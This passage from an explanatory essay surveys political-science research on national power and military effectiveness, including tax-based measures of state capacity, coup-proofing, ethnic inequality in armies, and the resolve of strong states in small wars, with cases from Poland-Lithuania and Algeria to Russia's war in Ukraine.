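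Their test cannot support their further claim that political organisation, rather than will, generalship, terrain or guerrilla tactics, explained North Vietnam's success, because it measured none of those four alternatives. It does show that South Vietnam's larger economy was a misleading guide to what its government could bring to the war. The test covered only four conflicts, picked partly because GNP had failed to predict their outcomes. It therefore can't establish that the corrected index would do better than GDP over the two centuries of wars in which the side with the larger GDP won 68 per cent of the time.

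### From tax effort to a dataset

Kugler continued the work with William Domke in *Comparing the Strength of Nations* (1986). Fisunoglu and colleagues cite that article to support including political capacity in any measure of power, and for the point that military capabilities rise disproportionately during a war. A wartime count of soldiers and weapons therefore partly reflects how much a government has already mobilised, while GDP weighted by political capacity is meant to estimate how much it could mobilise.

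*Relative political capacity* (Fisunoglu and Kang, 2023) reports that the dataset now covers 168 countries from 1960 to 2018. *Political performance measures* (TransResearch Consortium) defines the dataset's three components. Extraction is the ability to take a share of national output for public purposes. Reach is the ability to mobilise the population, which Organski and Kugler wanted to measure in 1977 but could not. Allocation compares how a government divides its revenue between competing priorities with the division that would maximise economic growth. That standard is of limited use for war, since a government that spent to maximise growth would probably buy very few weapons.

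One problem with the original ratio is that it compares each government only with others that have similar economies. Fisunoglu and colleagues think it works well for Britain and Germany but much less well for the United States and China. The ratio also tends to penalise rich countries. Each further tax increase is harder than the last, so Guatemala would find it easier to raise its taxes from 10 to 15 per cent of GDP than Belgium would to raise its taxes from 45 to 50 per cent.

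They therefore developed an absolute measure, which compares what a government collects with the most it could collect instead of with the average. If the estimated ceiling is 40 per cent of GDP, a government that collects 30 per cent is closer to its limit than one that collects 20 per cent. Their estimate of the ceiling takes account of education, the working population, mining, farming, exports and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They then multiply the result of the comparison by a score for social well-being based on life expectancy, so that the final measure runs from 0 to 1.

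The choice of measure affects current comparisons. China's GDP, adjusted for price differences, overtook that of the United States around 2015. When Fisunoglu and colleagues weighted GDP by the absolute measure, China only approached parity around 2019, partly because the American score was falling, a decline that accelerated after 2010. Life expectancy may well be a sign of competent government, but including it means a country can lose power on this index because its people are dying younger, even if its tax office works as well as before.

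### When money began to decide battles

Rulers did not always need an effective tax system to win. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, studied 374 European battles and found that after 1500, a ruler's revenue increasingly affected who won. In the contest formula, the value of m for money rose.

They attribute the change to what historians call the Military Revolution. After 1400, cannon could bring down in hours a medieval wall that had once held out for a year. Italian engineers responded with thick earth ramparts faced in brick, which could withstand cannon fire but were very expensive. Soldiers with firearms needed regular drill, so rulers began to keep them in permanent, paid armies. After 1650 they also kept professional navies, in which even a small English warship could cost more than the capital of the largest industrial companies. Armed forces regularly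 took at least 80 per cent of government spending. Money came to decide battles gradually.

Gennaioli and Voth explain the political effects with a model of two rulers. Each can centralise tax collection, but has to buy off or fight the local lords who collect taxes for themselves. The two rulers may then go to war, and the winner takes revenue from the loser.

If money has little effect on who wins a war, a richer ruler is about as likely to be defeated as a poorer one and has more to lose. The threat of war then discourages rulers from building up revenue, since doing so mainly creates a prize for someone else. This could help explain why the constant wars of medieval Europe did not produce strong states.

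If money has a large effect on who wins wars, the ruler of a cohesive country gains a lot by centralising, because the extra revenue pays for an army that will probably win. The ruler of a divided country finds every step towards central control harder and would probably lose to richer neighbours anyway, so it can be rational to give up on centralising. The same threat of war therefore leads some states to collect more revenue and others to collect less.

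Early modern governments diverged widely in the taxes and armies they raised. Between 1500 and 1780, the combined annual revenue of the major powers rose from 214 tons of silver to 4,400 tons. Tax per head, measured against urban wages, rose tenfold in England but fell slightly in the Ottoman Empire. Austria's army grew from 9,000 men in 1550 to 253,000 in 1780, while Ottoman forces grew only from 140,000 to 150,000. After seizing Silesia, Prussia more than doubled the tax collected there from much the same land and people, mainly by replacing private tax collectors with salaried officials and suppressing the assembly that represented local interests.

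Battles are an imperfect test of this. Gennaioli and Voth quote a seventeenth-century soldier who thought there were twenty sieges for every battle, and the expensive fortresses mattered most in sieges. Causation also ran in both directions, since victories brought in revenue. During the Seven Years War (1756–63), Frederick II of Prussia paid for a third to a half of his costs with money taken from occupied Saxony, Mecklenburg and Pomerania.

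### Poland-Lithuania

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a union of two countries under an elected king, is the extreme case of a state that could not extract revenue from its economy. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and 5 per cent of England's by 1780. The loss of almost a third of the Commonwealth's territory in 1772 accounts for only a small part of that fall.

Poland-Lithuania's nobles controlled the sejm, the national assembly, which had to approve taxes. Its decisions had to be unanimous, and from 1652 a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had decided. Many nobles saw this veto as protection against a king who might use a large army against them. In 1717 the sejm fixed the army at 24,000 men, and the actual number was usually lower. By 1780 the three neighbours that had taken Polish-Lithuanian territory in 1772 had much larger armies. Austria had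 about 250,000 soldiers, Prussia 180,000 and Russia 400,000.

The nobles' refusal to pay fits Gennaioli and Voth's model fairly well, but the Commonwealth did try to reform. In 1788 the sejm voted for an army of 100,000, and the next year it taxed income from nobles' land at 10 per cent. The tax raised much less than the reformers expected, and the army never reached its target. A new constitution abolished the single-deputy veto in 1791. Russia invaded in 1792, and by 1795 the three neighbours had divided up what was left of the country.

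Foreign powers added to the obstacle of domestic division. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to protect the Polish constitution, including the veto, because a neighbour that couldn't raise an army suited them. The Commonwealth's low revenue was therefore both a cause and, in part, a result of its military weakness. A regression on the structure of its economy would wrongly attribute the whole shortfall to its own political system.

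### Taxes as evidence of capacity

High taxes may also be a result of war. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* describes a long line of research in which outside threats push rulers and subjects to agree on higher taxes and a more centralised state. Organski and Kugler said their method did not suit developed countries, whose governments may choose to tax less than they could, but they made an exception for Israel because it was always preparing for war. If so, Israel's high score reflects the threat it faced, and a safer country with equally good tax officials would have scored lower.

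A defender of the measure can reply that a forecaster wants to know what a government will collect under threat, whatever the reason. Gennaioli and Voth provide a better answer. If threats alone produced high taxes, every European state would have raised them as competition intensified, but weaker states sometimes let them fall. War seems to bring out a capacity that only some states have. A forecast would still be safer if it compared countries under similar levels of threat or used figures from before the war.

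Oil causes a different distortion. Organski and Kugler included mining in the regression because they knew that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had high revenues without taxing their people much. But each percentage point of mining in output raises expected tax by only 0.119 percentage points. An oil state in 1970 with mining at 50 per cent of output, exports at 60 per cent and farming at 5 per cent would have an expected tax of about 29 per cent of GNP. If it collected 44 per cent, nearly all of it from taxes on oil companies, it would score 1.5, the same as country A with its efficient tax officials.

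The difference matters once the oil money runs out. Cárdenas, Ramírez and Tuzemen (2011), in *Commodity Dependence and Fiscal Capacity*, found that countries dependent on commodities such as oil have weaker tax systems that improve less over time. They argue that a government with easy income has little reason to build a better tax system. Such a government can still buy plenty of tanks while prices are high, so its score of 1.5 may be roughly right for a short war.

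Tax figures also leave out borrowing, which has paid for a large part of many wars. In early modern Europe, wartime military spending alone often exceeded tax revenue. Over the long run, a government that collects taxes well can generally borrow well too, because lenders look at future taxes. But a country with rich allies can borrow far more than its own taxes would justify.

Politics may also be hard to separate from wealth. Organski and Kugler's regression explained 58 per cent of the variation in tax rates, and they attributed the rest to political capacity, although the rest would also include errors in the data. Harrison (2004) found in *Why the Rich Won* that the level of economic development explained most of the differences in how far countries mobilised their economies in the two world wars. His evidence comes from total wars, in which almost every government was trying as hard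 as it could. North Vietnam is still a good reason to think that some poor governments do much better than we would expect from their income, but they may be exceptions.

Other measures of state capacity do not resolve the question. Hanson and Sigman (2021) point out that many of them are hard to distinguish from economic development or the type of government. In a doctoral thesis, Vaccaro found that the best-established measures correlate closely, but that replacing one with another in existing studies can completely change the conclusions. A result that holds for tax effort but not for another reasonable measure deserves little confidence.

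For military purposes, the most serious weakness of revenue as a measure is that it doesn't show how well a government spends the money. Two governments may each collect 25 per cent of GDP, and one may lose half its defence budget to inflated contracts. Organski and Kugler admitted that some money is lost after collection under every form of government, but they never separately tested their assumption that governments that collect revenue well also spend it well.

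### Russia and Ukraine

A country with a smaller economy can narrow the gap in military spending by devoting a larger share of its output to war, as Ukraine has done since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that in 2024 Russia spent 149 billion dollars on its military, or 7.1 per cent of GDP, and Ukraine spent 65 billion, or 34 per cent. On these figures, Russia's economy was 11 times the size of Ukraine's, but its military spending was only 2.3 times as large.

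Foreign aid closed much of the remaining gap. By SIPRI's count, Ukraine's own spending and the military aid it received in 2023 together came to about 91 per cent of what Russia spent. Foreign grants and loans also paid for pensions, schools and hospitals, which let the government put all its tax revenue into the military. Without that money, Ukraine could not have kept spending 34 per cent of GDP on its armed forces for long, however well it collected taxes. These comparisons use market exchange rates, which understate what Russia gets for its money, because it pays its soldiers and arms workers in roubles at Russian wages.

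Weapons production was only loosely related to wealth. NATO officials estimated in early 2024 that Russia was making about 250,000 artillery shells a month, while the United States and Europe together could make about 100,000 a month for Ukraine. NATO's members had more than 20 times Russia's GDP, but they had closed most of their production lines after the Cold War, and manufacturers were reluctant to build new ones until governments signed long contracts. The European Union promised Ukraine a million shells by March 2024 and had delivered about half by then. Russia had kept old factories and large stocks, and it also received millions of shells from North Korea.

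Drones are cheaper and need less heavy industry, and Ukraine did much better with them. Its government reported that the country made about 2.2 million in 2024, while President Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million. Both totals mix small quadcopters with long-range attack drones, so they don't show which side had the more useful fleet.

Russia ran short of workers before it ran short of money. Unemployment fell below 3 per cent as arms factories and the army competed for the same men, and the central bank raised its interest rate to 21 per cent in October 2024 to hold down inflation. After the unpopular compulsory call-up of September 2022, the government avoided a second one and paid volunteers large signing bonuses instead. Money became a tighter limit in 2025, when oil and gas revenue fell by about a quarter. The government had planned a budget deficit of 0.5 per cent of GDP, but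 the deficit reached 2.6 per cent. In January 2026 the government raised value-added tax from 20 to 22 per cent, making consumers cover part of the lost oil and gas revenue.

Ukraine had the opposite problem in its arms industry, where factories stood idle for lack of orders. Officials put the industry's capacity in 2025 at about 35 billion dollars a year, much more than the government could afford to buy. Denmark began paying Ukrainian manufacturers directly to supply Ukraine's army, and other countries copied the arrangement. New American aid almost stopped in 2025, and that December EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine 90 billion euros for 2026 and 2027. Foreign money can put idle factories to work, but Ukraine still had to find soldiers in its own population, which is much smaller than Russia's. In 2024 it lowered the minimum age of conscription from 27 to 25, but went no further despite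 American pressure.

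## Why do some armies fight worse than their resources suggest?

Armies with similar numbers and weapons can differ greatly in military effectiveness, the fighting power an army gets from given people and equipment. Effectiveness is not the same as winning. Caitlin Talmadge (2011) points out in *Explaining Military Effectiveness* that the Germans fought very well in both world wars and lost, while the Soviet Union fought badly against Finland in 1939–40 and won. Researchers disagree about whether differences in effectiveness come mainly from tactics, rulers' fear of coups, the mistreatment of ethnic minorities or economic development.

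### Surviving modern firepower

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts forecast how many soldiers the United States would lose driving Iraq out of Kuwait. The best forecast was more than twice the actual number, and most were over ten times too high. Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that such forecasts fail because analysts count troops and weapons but ignore "force employment", the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses them.

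By 1914, artillery and machine guns could kill almost any mass of soldiers who crossed open ground. By 1918 the armies on the Western Front had learned to move under fire by exposing themselves less. Biddle calls their methods the modern system. Small units use five of them:

- Cover and concealment: soldiers use ground, buildings and vegetation to block enemy fire or to stay out of sight.
- Dispersion: they spread out, so that one shell hits few of them.
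- Suppression: some fire at the enemy to keep heads down while others move.
- Small-unit manoeuvre: junior leaders choose their own routes, because no general can pick every ditch and hedge.
- Combined arms: infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft make up for one another's weaknesses.

On a larger scale, defenders arrange their forces in depth, with a thin front line, more positions behind it and reserves further back. Attackers who break through the front have to keep fighting while the reserves arrive. Attackers therefore concentrate their forces on a narrow stretch of front and accept risks elsewhere.

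These methods reduce the effect of superior firepower because an enemy can only hit what it can find and reach. Suppose a bombardment kills 20 per cent of exposed soldiers and nobody under cover. An army with 90 per cent of its soldiers exposed loses 18 per cent of them, and an army with 10 per cent exposed loses 2 per cent. If new weapons double the death rate among exposed soldiers, losses rise to 36 and 4 per cent. Better weapons therefore widen the gap in losses between armies that have mastered the modern system and armies that haven't.

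Many armies cannot adopt this way of fighting, often for political reasons. Defence in depth means letting the enemy take some territory, which a small country may refuse to do. Authoritarian governments worry about sergeants and lieutenants who make their own decisions. Soldiers from mutually hostile classes or ethnic groups may not trust each other enough to operate in small units. Conscripts who serve briefly never learn the skills it requires, and defence ministries often prefer buying equipment to paying for training.

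Biddle tested the theory with three historical cases, statistics and a computer simulation. *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book, notes that the three cases seemed to favor explanations based on numbers and technology. In March 1918 the Germans had few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers, yet they broke through a shallow British defense on the Somme. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked in Normandy with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, but a deep, well-hidden defense stopped them. In the third case, the Gulf War, Iraqi troops in poorly concealed positions faced skilled troops with advanced weapons.

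The statistical tests are weaker evidence because no large dataset recorded how armies used their forces, and Biddle had to rely on indirect indicators such as nationality. Most of his predictions held up. He also found that population, military spending and troop numbers predicted victory little better than chance, whereas Beckley's measures of resources correctly predicted the winner in 68 to 78 per cent of two-sided wars.

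Biddle used Janus, a combat model, to refight 73 Easting, a tank battle of the Gulf War. With the Iraqis' actual mistakes, the simulated Americans lost 2 armoured vehicles. When he corrected the mistakes, they lost about 48. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), a reply to critics of an earlier article, he explains that the model included only two Iraqi errors, badly prepared positions and poor warning of the attack, and otherwise assumed that Iraqi troops were as good as American ones. The figure of 48 therefore shows what American-quality soldiers might have done with Iraqi equipment, and no realistic reform of Saddam Hussein's army could have produced such soldiers. Correcting only one error did not save the Iraqis. Taking away some American technology while leaving both errors in place raised American losses about tenfold, so the model suggests that skill and technology worked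 together.

One of the critics, Daryl Press, argued that either skill or technology alone would have been enough for a one-sided victory. He cited the battle of Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired from close range and could not penetrate the armour of American M1 tanks. Biddle answers that at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored only between 4 and 11 hits in total there, at point-blank range, yet knocked out four M1s by hitting the thinner armour at the side or rear. Better gunners in better positions would presumably have destroyed more. Press was also explaining why the victory was one-sided, while Biddle was explaining why the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in its 1967 victory. Technology or skill alone might explain a one-sided victory, but such low losses probably needed both.

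### Rulers who fear their own generals

Some armies fight badly because their rulers organise them so that they cannot stage a coup. This is called coup-proofing, and it often makes them fight worse. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge, 2016) compares armies organised to prevent coups with armies organised to fight well in four areas.

| Activity | Army organised to fight other armies | Army organised to prevent coups |
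|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Competent officers rise and failures lose their commands | Loyal officers rise, and success in battle can end a career |
| Training | Frequent, realistic exercises for large and small units | Few exercises, little live ammunition, and no large units near the capital |
| Command | Officers in the field decide, within one clear chain of command | The ruler decides even minor matters and moves officers around often |
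| Information | Units share what they know with each other and with political leaders | Officers may not confer, informers watch them, and bad news stays hidden |

The skills that are useful in a war are also useful in a coup. A general who wins battles may also win the loyalty of other officers, and a large exercise can give plotters an excuse to move tanks towards the presidential palace. Talmadge finds that rulers who fear coups often obstruct military expertise. James Quinlivan's earlier account of coup-proofing held that rulers encourage technical expertise, because expert officers understand how risky a coup is.

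Rulers accept the weaker army that coup-proofing produces because a coup is usually a more urgent danger than an invasion. An invader has to fight its way to the capital, which normally leaves time to adapt, but a coup can succeed overnight. Suppose a ruler has a 10 per cent chance of losing power to a coup this year, and coup-proofing would cut it to 2 per cent. There is also a 5 per cent chance of a major war, in which coup-proofing would raise the ruler's chance of losing power from 20 to 50 per cent. Coup-proofing would still cut the ruler's total risk from about 11 per cent (10 + 5 × 0.2) to 4.5 per cent (2 + 5 × 0.5), even though it would make the country much more likely to lose a war.

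Many rulers also create a separate guard force to balance the army. Erica De Bruin found that such forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed but do not reduce their number. A ruler with a good guard force could let the regular army train properly, but few rulers who seriously fear a coup trust the guards to defeat a competent army.

The risk of a coup is highest where one person or a group of officers rules without strong institutions, and where past coups or a divided society have set soldiers against politicians. A well-organised ruling party makes coups much less likely, so a one-party state can risk having an effective army. This helps explain how communist China could fight the United States to a draw in Korea.

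Talmadge tested her theory on two pairs of warring countries: North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq. All four were dictatorships whose leaders constantly interfered in military affairs, so the presence or absence of political interference could not explain why some fought better. By her account, the two Vietnams also had equal populations and almost identical levels of development. Fisunoglu and colleagues considered the North far poorer, which would make its military performance even more impressive.

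North Vietnam's leaders promoted good officers and insisted on hard training. South Vietnam's leaders generally did the opposite, and their army fought poorly despite enormous American aid. But they ran its 1st Division more like the northern army, and in the major battles that Talmadge studied, that division fought about as well as North Vietnamese units.

Iraq provides a similar comparison over time. For most of the Iran-Iraq War, which began in 1980, both armies were coup-proofed and neither could win, although Iran had three times as many people and Iraq had better weapons. In 1986 Saddam Hussein began to run his elite Republican Guard on something close to merit, while keeping the old restrictions on other units. The Guard then quickly won a series of battles that ended the war in 1988. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes the reform to a change in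 what Saddam saw as the main threat.

These comparisons within one army are her best evidence, because culture, national wealth and type of government hardly changed. But they are not controlled experiments, because rulers choose which units to improve and may choose those that already have the best officers. Iraq also used nerve gas in its 1988 offensives, against an Iranian army worn down by eight years of war. Better organisation probably made the Guard more effective, but it is hard to say how much of the victory it explains.

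### Soldiers whom their government mistreats

Even a well-trained soldier may not want to fight for a government that has persecuted his family. Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020) measures this problem across two centuries. Each ethnic group in an army scores 0 if the government treated it as full citizens before the war, 0.5 if the government discriminated against it, and 1 if the government used collective violence against it. The army's inequality score is the average over all its soldiers:

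Military inequality = sum of (each group's share of the army × its treatment score)

Lyall gives an example in a summary for Good Authority, a political science website. Half of the soldiers in an army belong to a favoured group, a quarter to a marginalised group and a quarter to a repressed group. The army's score is (0.5 × 0) + (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 1), or about 0.38. Diversity alone does not raise the score, so an army of ten ethnic groups scores 0 if the government treats them all equally.

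Lyall collected data on nearly 850 armies in 250 wars since 1800. The political scientist Dan Reiter notes that these are conventional wars with at least 500 battle deaths, including some colonial and civil wars that the usual lists omit. According to an interview in EGAP's *Q&A with Members*, Lyall worked with 134 researchers who used sources in 21 languages, partly because existing datasets concentrated on Western wars.

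*Divided Armies* also scores performance. As Strange Matters' *Why Racists Lose Wars*, a magazine review, explains, an army starts at 1 and loses 0.25 for each of four failures:

- More of its soldiers die in combat than it kills.
- More than 10 per cent of its force deserts.
- More than 10 per cent of its force joins the enemy.
- It posts units behind its own troops to shoot those who retreat.

According to Lyall's summary, moving from low to high inequality raised an army's odds of losing more soldiers than the enemy by 50 per cent. It also made mass desertion 70 per cent more likely and mass defection 60 per cent more likely. A review in Lawfare reports that armies with extreme inequality had a 75 per cent predicted probability of unfavourable losses and mass desertion.

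The army of Kokand, a Central Asian state, scored 0.7. In 1865 fewer than 2,000 Russians stormed Tashkent, which had about 30,000 defenders, and lost only 25 men. Strange Matters says that Kokand's small arms were about as good as Russia's and its artillery was better. But about 30 per cent of its soldiers were Kirghiz, a people whom its ruler and his allies had massacred in the 1850s, and they deserted by the thousand. Kokand would have been scored for mass defection if the Russian commander had been willing to accept more than about a thousand defectors. A cut-off at 10 per cent can therefore miss a serious problem.

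Sudan is harder to interpret. Followers of the Mahdi, a religious leader, defeated better-armed Anglo-Egyptian forces between 1881 and 1885. His successor favoured a narrow ethnic group and used violence against most of the population, and in 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army destroyed the Sudanese forces at Omdurman. Lyall attributes the change to inequality. Beckley's 2010 study of military effectiveness uses Omdurman as an example of superior technology, since the British-led army had Maxim machine guns and modern rifles, and killed about 11,000 men while losing 49. Both Sudanese unity and British weapons had changed since 1885, so their effects can't be separated by comparing the two periods. Even willing soldiers would probably have died in large numbers if they had charged machine guns across open ground.

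Armies that draw soldiers from mistreated communities can still win. The Soviet Union killed an estimated 158,000 of its own soldiers during the Second World War to make the others stand firm, yet it defeated Germany. Lyall's results show that armies tend to fight worse when their soldiers' communities are mistreated, but having enough men and equipment can sometimes make up for this.

### Can economic development explain the differences?

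In a 2010 study, Beckley offers a simpler explanation, that richer countries produce better equipment and more skilled soldiers. He compared the two sides in several hundred battles from 1898 to 1987 and found that, man for man, the army from the country with the higher income per person regularly did better. He measured performance by the loss-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's, so a lower ratio means a more effective attacker.

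Biddle and Long's *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004) concluded that democracies seem to fight well because they tend to have educated people, good relations between soldiers and politicians, and a Western culture. When Beckley reused its data and added income per person to the statistical model, education no longer had a significant effect, and neither did most cultural differences, including the one between Israel and its Muslim opponents. Democracy was associated with worse performance once he controlled for the other factors. Military spending per soldier also stopped mattering in his fullest model, which suggests that a poor country cannot simply buy an effective army.

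His results for relations between soldiers and politicians are less clear. Countries with more recent coups than their opponents still fought worse after he allowed for income. But he acknowledges that counting coups is a poor way to measure these relations, since a ruler may have prevented coups by crippling the army. His study therefore neither confirms nor refutes Talmadge's argument.

Beckley's finding does not refute Biddle or Lyall either, because the data contained no direct measure of tactics, training, promotion or the treatment of ethnic groups. If rich countries fight better because they train their soldiers better, then in a model that includes income but not training, the whole effect will appear to come from income. Beckley's own explanation relies partly on training. Soviet T-62 tank engines, for example, reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the army kept many tanks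 in storage and its crews had little practice. He also argues that rich countries have fewer coups and civil wars, which makes it easier for them to build professional armies.

Development therefore probably predicts how well the average army at a given level of income fights, while organisation explains why particular armies do better or worse than that average. Iraq's army fought better in 1988 than in 1986, although the country had not become rich in between. South Vietnam's 1st Division fought better than the rest of the army, although its soldiers came from the same economy.

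Scholars disagree about how far an army's performance can depart from what its country's income would predict. Beckley treats effective armies from poor countries, such as North Vietnam's, as rare exceptions, and expects political and cultural obstacles to fade as countries grow richer. Talmadge's theory implies that a ruler who fears a coup can keep an army weak for as long as the fear lasts. Income also changes slowly, so it cannot explain why an army improves within two years.

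### Russia's invasion force in 2022

Most measures of resources favoured Russia when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By SIPRI's count, it had spent about 11 times as much as Ukraine on its military in 2021. Its output per person was more than twice Ukraine's, so a forecaster using Beckley's results would also have expected each Russian soldier to perform better. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours.

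Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport near Kyiv on the first day of the 2022 invasion, but Ukrainian attacks kept transport aircraft from bringing reinforcements. Armoured columns stayed on the roads, often without enough infantry to protect them, and one column more than 60 kilometres long stalled north of the capital. By early April the Russians had left the Kyiv region. In September a Ukrainian offensive broke through thinly held lines near Kharkiv.

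One explanation for Russia's poor performance at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine is that the plan was bad, whatever the quality of the army. President Putin expected little resistance and sent at most 190,000 people, by the US estimate, along several separate routes into a country of about 40 million. To keep the plan secret, commanders told many soldiers only hours beforehand that they were going to war, so they had no time to prepare. The government had also promised not to send conscripts, so many battalions had plenty of armoured vehicles but too few infantry.

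The plan explains much of the failure at Kyiv, but Russian units kept making basic mistakes after they knew Ukraine would fight. In May 2022 they lost dozens of armoured vehicles trying to cross the Siverskyi Donets river at Bilohorivka, where Ukrainian artillery shelled them as they crowded around the bridges. In early 2023 they repeatedly drove columns into minefields near Vuhledar. Biddle's theory would predict these failures of dispersion, concealment and combined arms in an army with modern weapons and poor training.

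The evidence for coup-proofing in Russia is mixed. Putin created a large national guard outside the army in 2016, and he allowed the Wagner company to build a private force with its own tanks. In June 2023 Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, turned that force against the military leadership and sent it towards Moscow. General Sergei Surovikin, who had organised Russia's successful defences in southern Ukraine but had close links to Prigozhin, lost his command soon afterwards. But Russia had also held very large exercises before the war, which a ruler terrified of the army would probably not have allowed. Russia's secrecy and fear of reporting bad news fit Talmadge's theory better than its training does.

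Lyall's theory accounts for less of what happened. Men from poor regions with large ethnic minorities, such as Tuva and Buryatia, died at much higher rates than men from Moscow, and British intelligence reported in late 2022 that Russia had probably begun to use blocking units. But poverty also made army pay more attractive in those regions, and far fewer Russian soldiers changed sides than Lyall counts as mass defection.

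Ukraine's strengths mattered as much as Russia's weaknesses. Its army had reformed since 2014 with help from Western trainers, and many reservists had fought in the Donbas. It also had American intelligence and portable anti-tank missiles. The same Russian force might have succeeded against an army that gave up quickly, as Afghanistan's had six months earlier.

### How both armies adapted

Russia improved first in defence. During the winter of 2022–23 it used newly mobilised soldiers to hold several belts of minefields and trenches in southern Ukraine, with reserves behind them. Ukraine attacked in June 2023 with new brigades that had Western tanks but only a few months' training together. The brigades advanced less than 20 kilometres on the main line of attack. Western tanks made no more difference there than British tanks had in Normandy, because the defence was deep and the attackers had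 too little practice in combined arms.

Small drones then changed how both armies fought. By 2025 drones caused most casualties, according to Ukrainian officials and many Western analysts. Pilots could watch roads and trenches all day and fly an explosive drone into a single vehicle or soldier, so movement within about 15 kilometres of the front became dangerous. Ukraine set up a separate drone branch of its forces in 2024, and later gave units points for confirmed hits and let them exchange the points for new equipment. Russia controlled some of its drones through long fibre-optic cables, so radio jamming could not stop them. It also created a specialised organisation called Rubicon, whose crews hunted Ukrainian drone pilots and supply vehicles.

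The Ukrainian and Russian armies learned in different ways. Ukraine often left volunteers and individual brigades to try new ideas, so inventions came quickly but spread unevenly. Russia was usually slower to start, but it could copy a successful method and order much of the army to adopt it. Russian infantry stopped attacking in large columns and began to slip between Ukrainian positions in groups of two or three, on foot or on motorcycles. This reduced their exposure, although commanders still accepted losses that few other armies would tolerate.

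By the end of 2025, the results were still poor for an army with Russia's resources. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties and Ukraine between 500,000 and 600,000. Russia's main offensives were advancing 15 to 70 metres a day. Attackers often lose more than defenders, so the casualty ratio of about two to one does not by itself show that Russian soldiers fought worse.

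Ukraine had growing problems too. In January 2026 its defence minister said about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. Lyall's measure would not have predicted this, because Ukraine did not systematically repress the groups its soldiers came from. Exhaustion is a more likely cause, since many men had served for years with no date for going home.

Drones are a serious test of Biddle's theory. He wrote in 2004 that only a technology able to find and destroy targets reliably in any terrain would make the modern system obsolete. By early 2026 drones had come closer to this than any earlier weapon, but bad weather, jamming, tree cover and underground shelters still protected many soldiers. Dispersion and concealment had become more important, and it was much harder to concentrate enough troops for a breakthrough because drones could spot and strike them before they reached the front. Both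 armies therefore held their lines with few soldiers and struggled to turn small gaps into large advances.

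## Why do strong states give up wars they could afford to continue?

A government can have enough money and soldiers to keep fighting and still decide that winning is not worth the loss of lives and money. The weaker side then wins without defeating the stronger side's army. The stronger side has run out of resolve, the willingness to accept such losses for an aim. Political scientists disagree about why this happens. Some think strong states have less at stake than their enemies, while others think strong states choose aims for which the losses are very hard to estimate in advance.

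### Unequal stakes

The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that strong states lose resolve because their survival is not in danger. He studied asymmetric wars, in which one side has far greater material power, and most of his examples were colonial wars after 1945. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000 men, but it lost the war there in 1954 despite having nearly 200,000.

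His argument is a chain of four steps:

1. Rebels in a distant country cannot invade the state they are fighting, so its survival is not at stake. They face occupation, so theirs is.
2. The stronger side therefore cares less about winning. The war has to compete with other goals for money, men and political attention, whereas a country fighting for its life puts the war first.
3. If the war drags on, casualties and taxes rise with little to show for them, and the public or the ruling elite divides over whether to continue.
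4. Opponents of the war become strong enough to make the government withdraw, although its army is undefeated.

On this account, politics limits how much effort a strong state puts into a war. Even at the peak of the Vietnam War, only about 0.25 per cent of the American population was serving there.

The rebels only have to avoid defeat and keep inflicting losses. Mack, drawing on Mao Zedong, points out that an occupying army that spreads out to control territory leaves its small garrisons vulnerable, while one that concentrates leaves other areas unguarded. Sending more troops solves this military problem but makes the war more expensive and less popular at home. Withdrawing some of them calms the public but weakens the remaining garrisons.

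### France in Algeria

Algeria was legally part of France, with about a million European settlers among some nine million Muslims, when the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in November 1954. François Mitterrand, then interior minister, said the only negotiation was war. French repression turned many Algerians against France, something the FLN had failed to do on its own. As the revolt spread, France recalled reservists, kept conscripts in uniform longer, and eventually had about 400,000 men in Algeria. It also offered concessions, but by then the rebels wanted more.

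In 1957 paratroopers under General Jacques Massu destroyed the FLN's network in Algiers, using torture on a large scale. According to Mack, the FLN never regained the military initiative. Less than five years later, France gave the FLN everything it had originally demanded.

The war had meanwhile badly damaged French politics. In May 1958 settlers and army officers revolted because they feared that the French government would negotiate. The revolt brought down the Fourth Republic and returned Charles de Gaulle to power. De Gaulle moved towards Algerian independence anyway, and in April 1961 he said publicly that Algeria cost France more than it brought in. Four generals attempted a coup that month, but it failed. In April 1962 about 90 per cent of those who voted in mainland France approved the peace agreement.

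The end of Mack's chain fits Algeria very well, since an undefeated army left because of politics at home, but the beginning fits less well. For years French governments of several parties treated Algeria as part of the country and did not behave as if little was at stake. By 1961, though, soldiers had twice revolted over the war, and continuing it had arguably become a greater danger to the French state than losing Algeria. Mack allows for this when he says that the divisions a war causes become part of the harm it does.

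### Brutality and casualties

Mack thought that any kind of government could lose in this way. Merom (2003), in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, argues that democracies are especially likely to. He writes that they "find it extremely difficult to escalate the level of violence and brutality" enough to win (quoted in Arreguín-Toft's 2005 review of the same title).

He starts from the fact that a democracy depends on its citizens for soldiers. Some of those citizens, particularly in the educated middle class, will tolerate fewer casualties and less brutality than the government thinks the war requires. Elections, courts and a free press give this minority influence over policy. The government struggles to satisfy both objections because brutality often saves its own soldiers' lives. An army loses fewer men by shelling a village than by searching it on foot, but shelling kills more civilians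 and provokes more protest.

Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* finds that the French debate over the Algerian War never really focused on battle deaths, perhaps because most conscripts ran no great risk. People who opposed the war on practical grounds talked mainly about money. Others objected to the army's conduct or feared what the war was doing to the French state.

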